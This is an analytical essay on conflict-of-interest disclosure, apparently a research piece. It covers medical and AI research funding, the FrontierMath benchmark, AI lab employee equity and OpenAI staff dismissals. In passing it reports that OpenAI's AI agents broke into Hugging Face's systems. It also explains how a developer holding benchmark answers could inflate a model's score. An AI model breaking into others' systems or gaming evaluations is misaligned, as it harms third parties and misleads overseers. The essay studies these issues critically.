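The internists also noticed rigour, but they marked down rigorous company trials about as much as weak ones. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that readers should judge a trial by its design and data rather than its funder. The Cochrane review is a reason to disagree with him, since checks on design seem to miss something that favours sponsors. But applying the same discount to every company trial seems automatic rather than adjusted for each trial's likely bias, and it gives companies less reason to pay for better trials.

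Other experiments have found little or no reaction. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a trial in which general practitioners read abstracts of real company-funded drug trials. Some versions mentioned neither the funder nor the authors' ties, some named the funder, and some gave both. Disclosure had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions, though the researchers could not rule out a small one.

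John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, give two reasons why some experiments exaggerate the effect of disclosure. Participants who read several abstracts in a row with different funders can easily tell what is being tested. They also know that a good doctor is supposed to distrust industry money and may answer accordingly. Neither problem arises when people read a single paper as part of their normal work.

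John and colleagues ran a trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. Its reviewers don't normally see authors' disclosures. For each manuscript, the researchers' software emailed the disclosures to some reviewers and not to others, so they could compare reviews of the same paper. Editors didn't know about the trial. The main analysis covered 888 manuscripts that had at least one review from each group.

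Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave manuscripts an average score of 2.74 on a five-point scale of overall desirability for publication, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For the 319 manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. The interval for that 0.11 difference is −0.05 to 0.26, so disclosure probably lowered these papers' scores by no more than 0.05 points, if at all. In earlier research, the journal's editors had said that it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

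In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosures by email remembered seeing them. Reviewers said conflicts were important and strongly believed that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers averaged 2.67, compared with an actual average of 2.69. Of 221 reviewers asked whether a disclosure had changed their written comments, 81% answered "not at all".

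One weakness is that many of the declared conflicts were fairly mild. The form also covers grants from governments and universities, and only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts reported commercial funding. Ignoring a government grant is often the right response. Commercially funded papers scored 2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without. John and colleagues warn that they had too little data to compare types of funder properly, but the interval for the difference (−0.24 to 0.30) excludes a drop close to 0.4 points.

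The reviewers probably didn't know what to do with the information. John and colleagues note that journals give no guidance on whether a serious conflict calls for rejection, closer attention to the methods or a second opinion. They suggest that editors could send such papers to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods. This sounds more promising than making the disclosure more prominent, because it gives somebody a specific job. Disclosure may have helped in ways the trial didn't measure. The journal's editors saw every author's declaration throughout, and outsiders can use published declarations to study whole fields, as Ahn and colleagues did.

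Patients have even less information than peer reviewers for judging how a conflict of interest might affect the advice they get. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital. All of them had appointments with physicians who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. A randomly chosen group received a written disclosure. These patients knew more about the conflicts, but the researchers found no significant effect on their trust in the physician or on whether they kept the appointment.

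The patients may have thought about the payments and decided they didn't matter. But a patient who has waited weeks for a specialist can't easily find another, and can't tell from a letter about consulting fees whether the proposed treatment is good. Regulators with only one evaluation of an AI model might be in a similar position.

### Does declaring change the person who declares?

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from a game with jars of coins, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used to study advice. It worked like this:

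1. An "estimator" saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, and had to guess how much money was in it. More accurate guesses earned the estimator more.
2. An "adviser", who had been able to examine the jar closely, gave the estimator a suggested value before the guess.
3. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was high.
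4. Some estimators whose adviser had a conflict learned about it along with the suggestion, and their advisers knew this. The rest did not learn about it.

Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. So disclosure raised the suggestions by roughly as much as the conflict itself had.

Estimators who knew about the conflict did subtract more from the suggestion, but not enough to offset the extra $4. In this game, disclosure therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect. Their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, and they earned less, while their advisers earned more.

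This failure to take enough off biased advice is called insufficient discounting, and even estimators who aren't naive can make it. Someone who knows that an adviser wants a high guess still doesn't know whether the suggestion is $2 or $10 too high. People also tend to stay close to the first number they hear, even when they have reason to distrust it. Someone reading a developer's own estimate of a model's risk would face the same two problems, even if they knew exactly who pays the researchers.

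Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that it helped to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. This suggests that a second assessment from someone without the conflict would help readers more than a longer declaration, although someone who already has unbiased advice may not need the biased advice at all.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, where an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice can exaggerate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, where an adviser who has disclosed a conflict feels entitled to give more biased advice because the estimator has been warned. Cain and colleagues tested both mechanisms in their 2011 experiments and concluded that each can make advice more biased.

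Strategic exaggeration is deliberate, so a professional who wants to give honest advice should be able to avoid it, but moral licensing can affect even someone who means well. For example, a researcher at an AI developer who discloses their employer at the top of a paper might then worry a little less about interpreting the results generously, without deciding to mislead anyone.

Researchers have studied moral licensing well beyond conflicts of interest, usually by testing whether people who have just done something good then behave worse. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies found a small to moderate average effect (about 0.3 standard deviations), with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Licensing is therefore plausibly real but weaker than the published studies suggest. The meta-analysis doesn't show that a disclosure line at the end of a journal article has the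 same effect as telling an estimator about a bonus.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. If a surgeon recommends an operation after disclosing that she earns money from it, the patient may worry that saying no would sound like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied this fear of signalling distrust in *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), using three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money at stake. They found that disclosure can increase the pressure to follow advice even when people trust it less. In related experiments, the pressure was weaker if the disclosure came from a third party or people could decide in private.

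This effect should hardly matter for published research, because a reader can ignore a report without offending anyone. It is more likely to matter in meetings, such as when a developer's safety researcher briefs an official they know well.

A disclosure can also make people trust an adviser more. Researchers studied recordings of consultations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, where some surgeons told patients that surgeons tend to recommend surgery. Both in these recordings and in a randomised laboratory experiment, such disclosures were associated with people trusting the physician more and being more likely to choose the treatment the physician specialised in. Patients may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, and it might well be one, but an honest surgeon can still be biased towards surgery.

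### When people can avoid the conflict

Advisers in the coin-jar game could not avoid their conflict of interest. In 2014 Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, who had also worked on the coin-jar study, published three experiments, again with real money, in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. More advisers turned it down when they had to disclose it. The same happened when disclosure was voluntary, apparently because advisers liked being able to say that they had nothing to declare.

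The best argument for disclosure rules is probably that they can discourage people from accepting consulting jobs or buying shares that they would later have to disclose. This benefit doesn't depend on readers correcting for bias, so experiments on readers can miss much of it. If a rule led half of all researchers to refuse industry money, a trial like John and colleagues' could still find that the remaining disclosures had no effect on reviewers.

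But people have to be able to avoid the conflict without giving up too much. An academic can usually turn down a speaking fee, but a developer's employee can't turn down their salary without leaving the job, and an outside evaluator may be unable to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. The coin-jar game is the closer comparison for those conflicts, and it gives no reason to expect disclosure alone to reduce bias.

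### How far do the laboratory results carry over?

The coin-jar game left out much of what might keep a professional honest, since the advisers had no reputation to protect and nobody could punish them. Experiments that add such features have had mixed results. When one pair of researchers let people pay to penalise advisers who had misled them, disclosure no longer had the same perverse effect. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a version of the game reputations to protect and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They also suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

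Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in games where it is unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. A participant who catches an adviser in a lie knows whom to blame and roughly how far to discount the advice. Bias outside these games is usually harder to spot. A doctor may sincerely believe in the drug she is paid to talk about, and a patient may never learn whether another drug would have worked better.

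This criticism seems right, and it probably applies to AI safety as well. An evaluator who underestimates a model's capabilities may have made a defensible choice at every step, and it could take years to discover that the conclusion was wrong, if anyone ever does. Until then, feedback and sanctions can't do much. But the coin-jar advisers knew that they were inflating their suggestions, so the game is also a poor model of a researcher who sincerely believes a biased result.

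The link between company sponsorship and favourable results has the broadest support, from thousands of trials, but its cause is still disputed. Incomplete declaration is also well documented, because researchers can check papers against payment records. The evidence that peer reviewers ignore disclosures is strong for one journal, and the experiment would be fairly easy to repeat at others. The evidence for larger increases in bias after disclosure, for pressure to follow distrusted advice, and for people avoiding conflicts they would have to declare comes mainly from games and hypothetical scenarios. Anyone designing a rule for AI evaluators should therefore be cautious about claims that disclosure makes people more biased, and equally cautious about assuming that readers will correct for what evaluators declare.

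## Do AI papers and benchmarks disclose their industry ties?

Readers can only take a conflict of interest into account if somebody has declared it, and AI researchers often don't declare theirs. Only some of the main conferences require authors to declare their interests. The best count of undisclosed ties comes from social media research, a neighbouring field that depends on some of the same companies.

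### What conferences require

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so conference rules largely serve the purpose that the ICMJE form serves in medicine. Authors whose papers are accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, must disclose all funding and competing interests that could create a conflict of interest, under its *Funding Transparency Statement*. The funding question goes back 36 months before submission, like most of the medical form, and covers support for any part of the work, including staff and data collection.

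The biggest difference is that medical journals can collect the form before they decide on a paper, whereas NeurIPS authors add their disclosure to the final version, after acceptance. The 2020 version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* explained that reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, and that a list of funders could reveal the authors. Disclosing late probably does less harm than it seems to, since reviewers in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* trial hardly reacted to disclosures. But it makes it hard to send a paper with a serious conflict to an extra reviewer, the remedy the trial's researchers suggested.

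NeurIPS (2026) collects some information before review to stop people from judging the work of relatives, former supervisors, recent co-authors and colleagues. Authors and reviewers list their jobs from the past three years, including part-time consulting, in a public profile that readers can check. Reviewers can't see papers by anyone with the same employer. The job history doesn't include grants or shares, so a reviewer with a Google grant could still judge a paper by Google employees.

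FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, came closer to the medical form. In 2022 it told authors to list grants, jobs, royalties and consulting fees from the previous 36 months, and to include anything they were unsure about. It added that "a disclosure does not indicate a bias", which is correct and may make people more willing to disclose.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) point out that the ACL did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although the same researchers must do so when they publish in academic journals. They suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

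Conference rules also apply late. AI researchers usually post a paper on arXiv, a public website that does not require peer review, months before the conference version appears. Some influential papers never go to a conference.

### Ties that readers can see

Bosten and Kleinberg downloaded nearly everything that the ACL's conferences, workshops and journals had published since 2000. They used software to identify which of the authors' listed affiliations were companies. Of 58,687 papers, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022.

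Bosten and Kleinberg treat all of these papers as having a conflict of interest. But the papers list these affiliations under the authors' names, so the figure measures how involved companies are in the field, not how much researchers hide. It also misses professors who have a grant from Google but don't work there, so the share of papers with some financial tie is probably much higher.

Even visible ties are hard to count consistently. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) gives a company share of 13.3% for 2022, based on an earlier count of the ACL's archive. When the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers from one leading ACL conference that year, 44 had an author at a company. That conference attracts unusually many company papers, which explains some of the difference, but these percentages still need to be quoted with an explanation of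 how the researchers got them.

Aitken and colleagues also found that 87 of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, and companies build nearly all such models. Requiring authors to declare this as a conflict would be pointless if anyone can download the model, because its maker has little influence over any particular researcher. Free computing credits or early access to an unreleased model are more worrying, since the company can withdraw them. Aitken and colleagues caution that relying on companies doesn't prove that companies have captured the field. Proving capture would take evidence of intent, or some way of knowing what researchers would have studied otherwise.

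### Ties that readers can't see

Finding undisclosed ties requires comparing papers with a separate record of who paid the researchers. Medicine has Open Payments, a US database in which drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors. Technology companies have no similar duty to report what they pay academics, but they announce some of their grants.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its funding or fellowships, but they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. These figures can't give a rate of non-disclosure, because the first counts people and the second counts papers, and one grant might lead to ten papers or none. The study's better evidence is that several authors named a company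 as their funder and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues guess that researchers see their own ties as unimportant, and don't think anyone is deliberately hiding them.

Three months later, the same four researchers published a much more careful count, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals, then searched publication records and company announcements for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A link counted if, within the journal's own disclosure period (three to five years, depending on the journal), an author had worked for one of these companies, received its funding or written a paper with one of its employees.

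About 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie (95% credible interval 43% to 55%), but a reader could have spotted a tie in only 20% of all the papers. The difference, about 29 percentage points, is the "nearly one-third" in the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie, compared with 49% of all the papers. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about a paper's ties from the declaration.

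For about 35% of the papers with a named academic editor, the editor also had a recent link to one of the four companies, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, but this figure is much less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

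Even the 49% may overstate the problem. The most common tie was a past collaboration, so an author who once wrote a paper with somebody at Microsoft counts the same as an author with a large grant from Meta. A tie counts even if the new paper is about a different company's platform. Many scientists wouldn't consider a former co-author a competing interest, and I doubt most readers would either. The researchers kept their dataset private to avoid identifying individuals, so outsiders can't check how they classified a particular paper.

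But they could not detect shareholdings, most consulting or unrestricted gifts. When they compared public records with editors' CVs, the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The true figure for all ties is therefore probably higher than 49%, although the figure for ties that anyone should worry about is probably lower.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI, because AI papers may well show more of their ties openly. More than a quarter of the language-processing papers had an author who listed a company as their employer, compared with only 8% of the social media papers. The method would still work for AI safety papers, at least for grants and jobs that leave a public trace.

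Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct any papers that broke their rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). He and his co-authors also suggest a simpler fix. Instead of "no competing interests", independent authors could write that they have never been funded by, collaborated with or worked for any social media company. Authors are less likely to sign such a specific statement without thinking, and other people can check it more easily. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors' own declaration mentions accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences.

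### The comparison with tobacco

Concern about company money in AI research is older than these counts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding research that drew attention away from the harms of smoking. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists.

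Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 professors they could classify, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they added past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had at least one of these ties.

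The true share of professors who had received a grant or award could be anywhere from 29% to 73%, depending on how many of the 118 unclassified professors had received one. The 84% includes people whose only tie was an internship many years ago. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite universities don't represent academia as a whole, but others have been less careful. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the paper for the claim that a "large majority" of computer science faculty have had such funding or jobs.

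Abdalla and Abdalla concede several objections to the tobacco comparison themselves:

- Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm.
- It is much easier to link a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy.
- Academics often can't study a company's systems without its cooperation, so even the company's critics may need ties to it.
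- Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions. No comparable documents exist for technology companies' academic funding, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies are deliberately trying to distort research.

They kept the comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which they found made sceptical colleagues take conflicts of interest more seriously. That may be effective, but it also encourages readers to assume deliberate deception, the least supported part of the comparison. The objections do not refute the weaker claim that companies can change what a field studies just by choosing whom to fund, even if every researcher is honest.

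### Missing affiliations in an AI policy article

In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article didn't list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. Regulation could affect all of these companies.

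The article had listed only university affiliations. In October 2024 its authors added a note that several of them had other affiliations and that the piece reflected their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that this still didn't disclose the conflicts. They are right, because the note doesn't identify which authors had other affiliations or which companies were involved.

Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden", because that implies a motive they haven't established. Several of these jobs were common knowledge in the field. But the article was aimed at policymakers, who might not have known about them, and naming the companies would have taken one more line.

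### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case was more serious because the undisclosed funder also had the answers to the test. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created FrontierMath to measure how well AI models do very difficult mathematics. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns the problems and received them and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch was still finalising when it published this account.

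More than 60 mathematicians contributed. To prevent leaks, they signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would get the solutions.

The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper on arXiv didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, posted a few hours before the o3 announcement, acknowledged OpenAI's support. OpenAI then reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, which Epoch had not yet verified.

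Epoch still hadn't told the public who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. That came out in January 2025, after an online post complained about the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, explained that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, and it hadn't named the lab.

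Epoch later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public didn't know about OpenAI's involvement, but not why many of the mathematicians didn't know they were working for an AI company. This may have been an oversight, since the people recruiting mathematicians may not have been the ones negotiating with OpenAI, but it deprived contributors of a fact that could have changed their decision to take part.

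### What disclosure would have fixed

With earlier disclosure, some of the mathematicians might have refused to help an AI company measure its progress, and others might have asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. Readers would also have known in November that an AI company might have the unpublished problems, and they could have treated the o3 result more cautiously in December.

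An ordinary funding statement would have achieved only part of this. The fifth version of the paper truthfully thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI owns the test and has most of the answers. A useful disclosure for a benchmark has to cover what the funder received as well as what it paid.

But even with full disclosure, OpenAI would still have had the solutions. A developer with the answers could train a model on them, which would make the model's score meaningless. It could also test many versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever scored best. That score would overstate the model's ability even if no version had trained on the problems. Other developers didn't have the same access, so comparisons between companies could also be unfair.

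There is no good evidence that OpenAI did either. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company hadn't used them at all to guide o3's development. This is fairly plausible, since OpenAI had probably had the problems for only a few months. But outsiders had no way to check, and a verbal promise is hard to enforce.

The holdout set was a better safeguard. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but not the solutions, and to test models on them independently. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the other 250, that would suggest access to the solutions had inflated its score.

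This check can detect only a large effect. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the two sets, even if they were equally difficult. OpenAI would also have the problem statements, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. A set that OpenAI had never seen would have been safer.

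Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its *Funders* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The page also lists clients, including Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, though it may omit work worth less than $30,000. OpenAI is listed for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data.

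This is much better than what readers had in November 2024, but although Epoch gives amounts for most donors, it gives none for clients. A reader can see that OpenAI is a repeat customer but can't tell whether it provides 1% of Epoch's income or 20%. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. That disclosure doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Epoch owns shares in a developer whose models it tests.

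## What can disclosure add for researchers employed by AI developers?

When OpenAI's own researchers write a paper, adding "the authors work for OpenAI" at the end gives readers almost no new information, because the byline already includes their employer. Disclosure would have added more for FrontierMath, since many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

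The byline looks the same for researchers with very different stakes. Anthropic's co-founders include researchers who still publish safety papers, and their bylines show the same company name as that of someone who joined last month. Readers can't see how many shares each author has, when they can sell them, or whether a bonus depends on releasing the model. They also can't see who at the company approved the text, which results the company withheld, or what the authors have promised not to say.

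### What employees own and when they can sell it

When Anthropic went public, outsiders got a detailed look at how much its staff own as a group. The company published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. It priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on 19 November, according to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

Many employees have options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from the filing that the shares covered by outstanding options at the end of June were worth $98.2 billion more than it would have cost to buy them, and that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. That is roughly $18.5 million per employee. The average is only a rough guide, because some options may belong to people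 who have left, and early employees probably have far more than recent ones. The filing doesn't give enough detail to work out what a typical researcher owns.

Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that, for most of these units, the employee had to work for four years to earn the full grant and the flotation also had to go ahead. So an employee who published a reassuring paper about Claude in the summer of 2026 might have had a personal stake in a successful flotation a few months later, and readers could not have learned this from the byline.

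Shares can influence a researcher through their price and through her job. The price incentive is probably weak for most papers, because a single safety paper would rarely move the share price of a $1.5 trillion company. But employees usually forfeit unvested shares, meaning those they haven't yet earned, if they resign or the company fires them. A researcher with $3 million in unvested shares has a strong reason not to annoy the people who decide whether she stays, even if her papers couldn't affect the share price. A useful declaration would therefore separate vested from unvested shares.

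The timing of sales matters too. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further release dates well into 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two opportunities, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They must set up the plan at least 30 days before a sale, and many must wait 60.

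These plans make insider trading harder, since a researcher who sees a bad test result on Monday can't sell her shares on Tuesday. But she also knows weeks ahead when she would benefit from a high share price. If her plan sells shares on 15 March, she has a small reason to prefer that a worrying paper comes out after that date. An employee who wants to sell her shares to remove a conflict may also have to wait months because of the restrictions.

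Length of service is a poor guide to how many shares someone still owns. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an offer that let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell shares for about $4.7 billion in total. In an earlier buyback, people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An early employee might therefore have sold at every opportunity or kept everything.

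Charitable pledges further complicate disclosure. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are revocable. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the flotation, which would be worth about $280 million at the final price. By the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees who pledge shares to charity also receive special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge. Someone who has pledged most of their shares has less personal wealth at stake, but may care just as much about the share price because they care about the charity. An author who declares a pledge should also say whether it is binding.

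### Review before publication

An employee's paper usually needs the company's approval, and readers rarely learn what the reviewers changed. Some review is justified because a paper might contain customers' data or instructions for a cyberattack. But reviewers may also remove material because it would embarrass the company.

The evidence that AI developers influence what their researchers publish comes mostly from journalists and former staff. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described a "chilling effect" there on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He told *Fortune* (2024) that the communications and lobbying teams had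 a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to *Fortune*. Kokotajlo had left because he no longer trusted the company, and his account alone can't establish how often it blocked or altered papers.

Researchers employed by a developer could disclose which of its departments reviewed their paper and whether the review changed any conclusions. This would be more useful than disclosing only that the company reviewed the paper, which would be true of nearly everything developers publish. METR did roughly this when it reported that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions or tone of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. A similar statement from a developer's employee would be less credible, because the reviewer also pays the employee's salary.

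### Promises not to criticise

A confidentiality agreement stops someone from revealing private information, while a non-disparagement agreement can stop them from criticising the company even on the basis of public information.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose equity he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from the non-disparagement promise, except where it bound both sides.

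While those terms were in force, outsiders could infer very little from former employees' silence. The terms also affected papers by current employees, because a former colleague who knew a published claim was misleading might have been unable to say so. An ordinary declaration couldn't have fixed the problem, since admitting to the agreement would have breached it. Authors can usefully declare such terms only if the company lets them, and the simplest way for it to do that is to publish its standard employment and exit agreements.

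### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Even without a non-disparagement agreement, employees may not know what they can safely say or to whom. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

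According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but didn't specify what the information was or how they had mishandled it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

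The employees say these reasons were pretexts, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him during his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

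Wang wrote that OpenAI had cited a different reason, her access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she finished. She said she later opened a confidential email by accident and told the executive.

In a joint letter, the three said they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's new model designs to a news site, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

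On 9 October OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Public information doesn't settle who is right, and the two accounts may overlap. An employee could share something with an outside evaluator, sincerely believing this was normal, while the written policy prohibited it. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI had tolerated such sharing before and enforced the policy evenly. In September, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed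 to say so. OpenAI tolerated these posts for a few weeks, which is modest evidence that it didn't fire them for criticism alone, but weaker evidence about whether it objected to their contact with evaluators.

An earlier case has some similarities. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his internal warnings had cost him his job.

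The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on which account is correct. If employees can't tell which conversations got their colleagues fired, their safest choice is to have fewer conversations. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work with outside safety organisations and it is finalising contracts with more assessors. It could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three dismissals by publishing its rules on what safety staff may share with these organisations and assessors.

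### What a fuller declaration could look like

Suppose a researcher has worked for two years at Halden, a fictional developer whose shares trade at $80. She publishes a paper reporting that Halden's new model rarely hides its reasoning from the software that monitors it. The table lists what she might declare.

| Her declaration | What a reader could infer | What a reader could not infer |
|---|---|---|
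| "I own 10,000 Halden shares and will receive 30,000 more over the next two years if I stay." | Leaving today would cost her shares worth $2.4 million. | Whether this affected the paper |
| "My trading plan sells 4,000 shares two weeks after publication." | She gains if the price holds up until then. | Whether she had any say over the publication date |
| "My bonus depends partly on releasing this model by June." | A worrying result could cost her money. | Whether she would have reported one anyway |
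| "Halden's legal, security and communications staff reviewed the paper. They removed one attack method and softened a sentence in the abstract." | The company influenced the wording. | What the authors left out because they expected objections |
| "We ran eight tests and report six. Halden withheld two for security reasons, and one of those was less favourable." | The full results are somewhat worse than the published ones. | How much worse, or whether security was the real reason |
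| "I can't discuss unreleased models, but I have made no promise not to criticise Halden." | She can legally criticise the company using public information. | Whether she could do so without harming her career |
| "Nobody outside Halden has repeated these tests." | The results have had no independent check. | Whether they would survive one |

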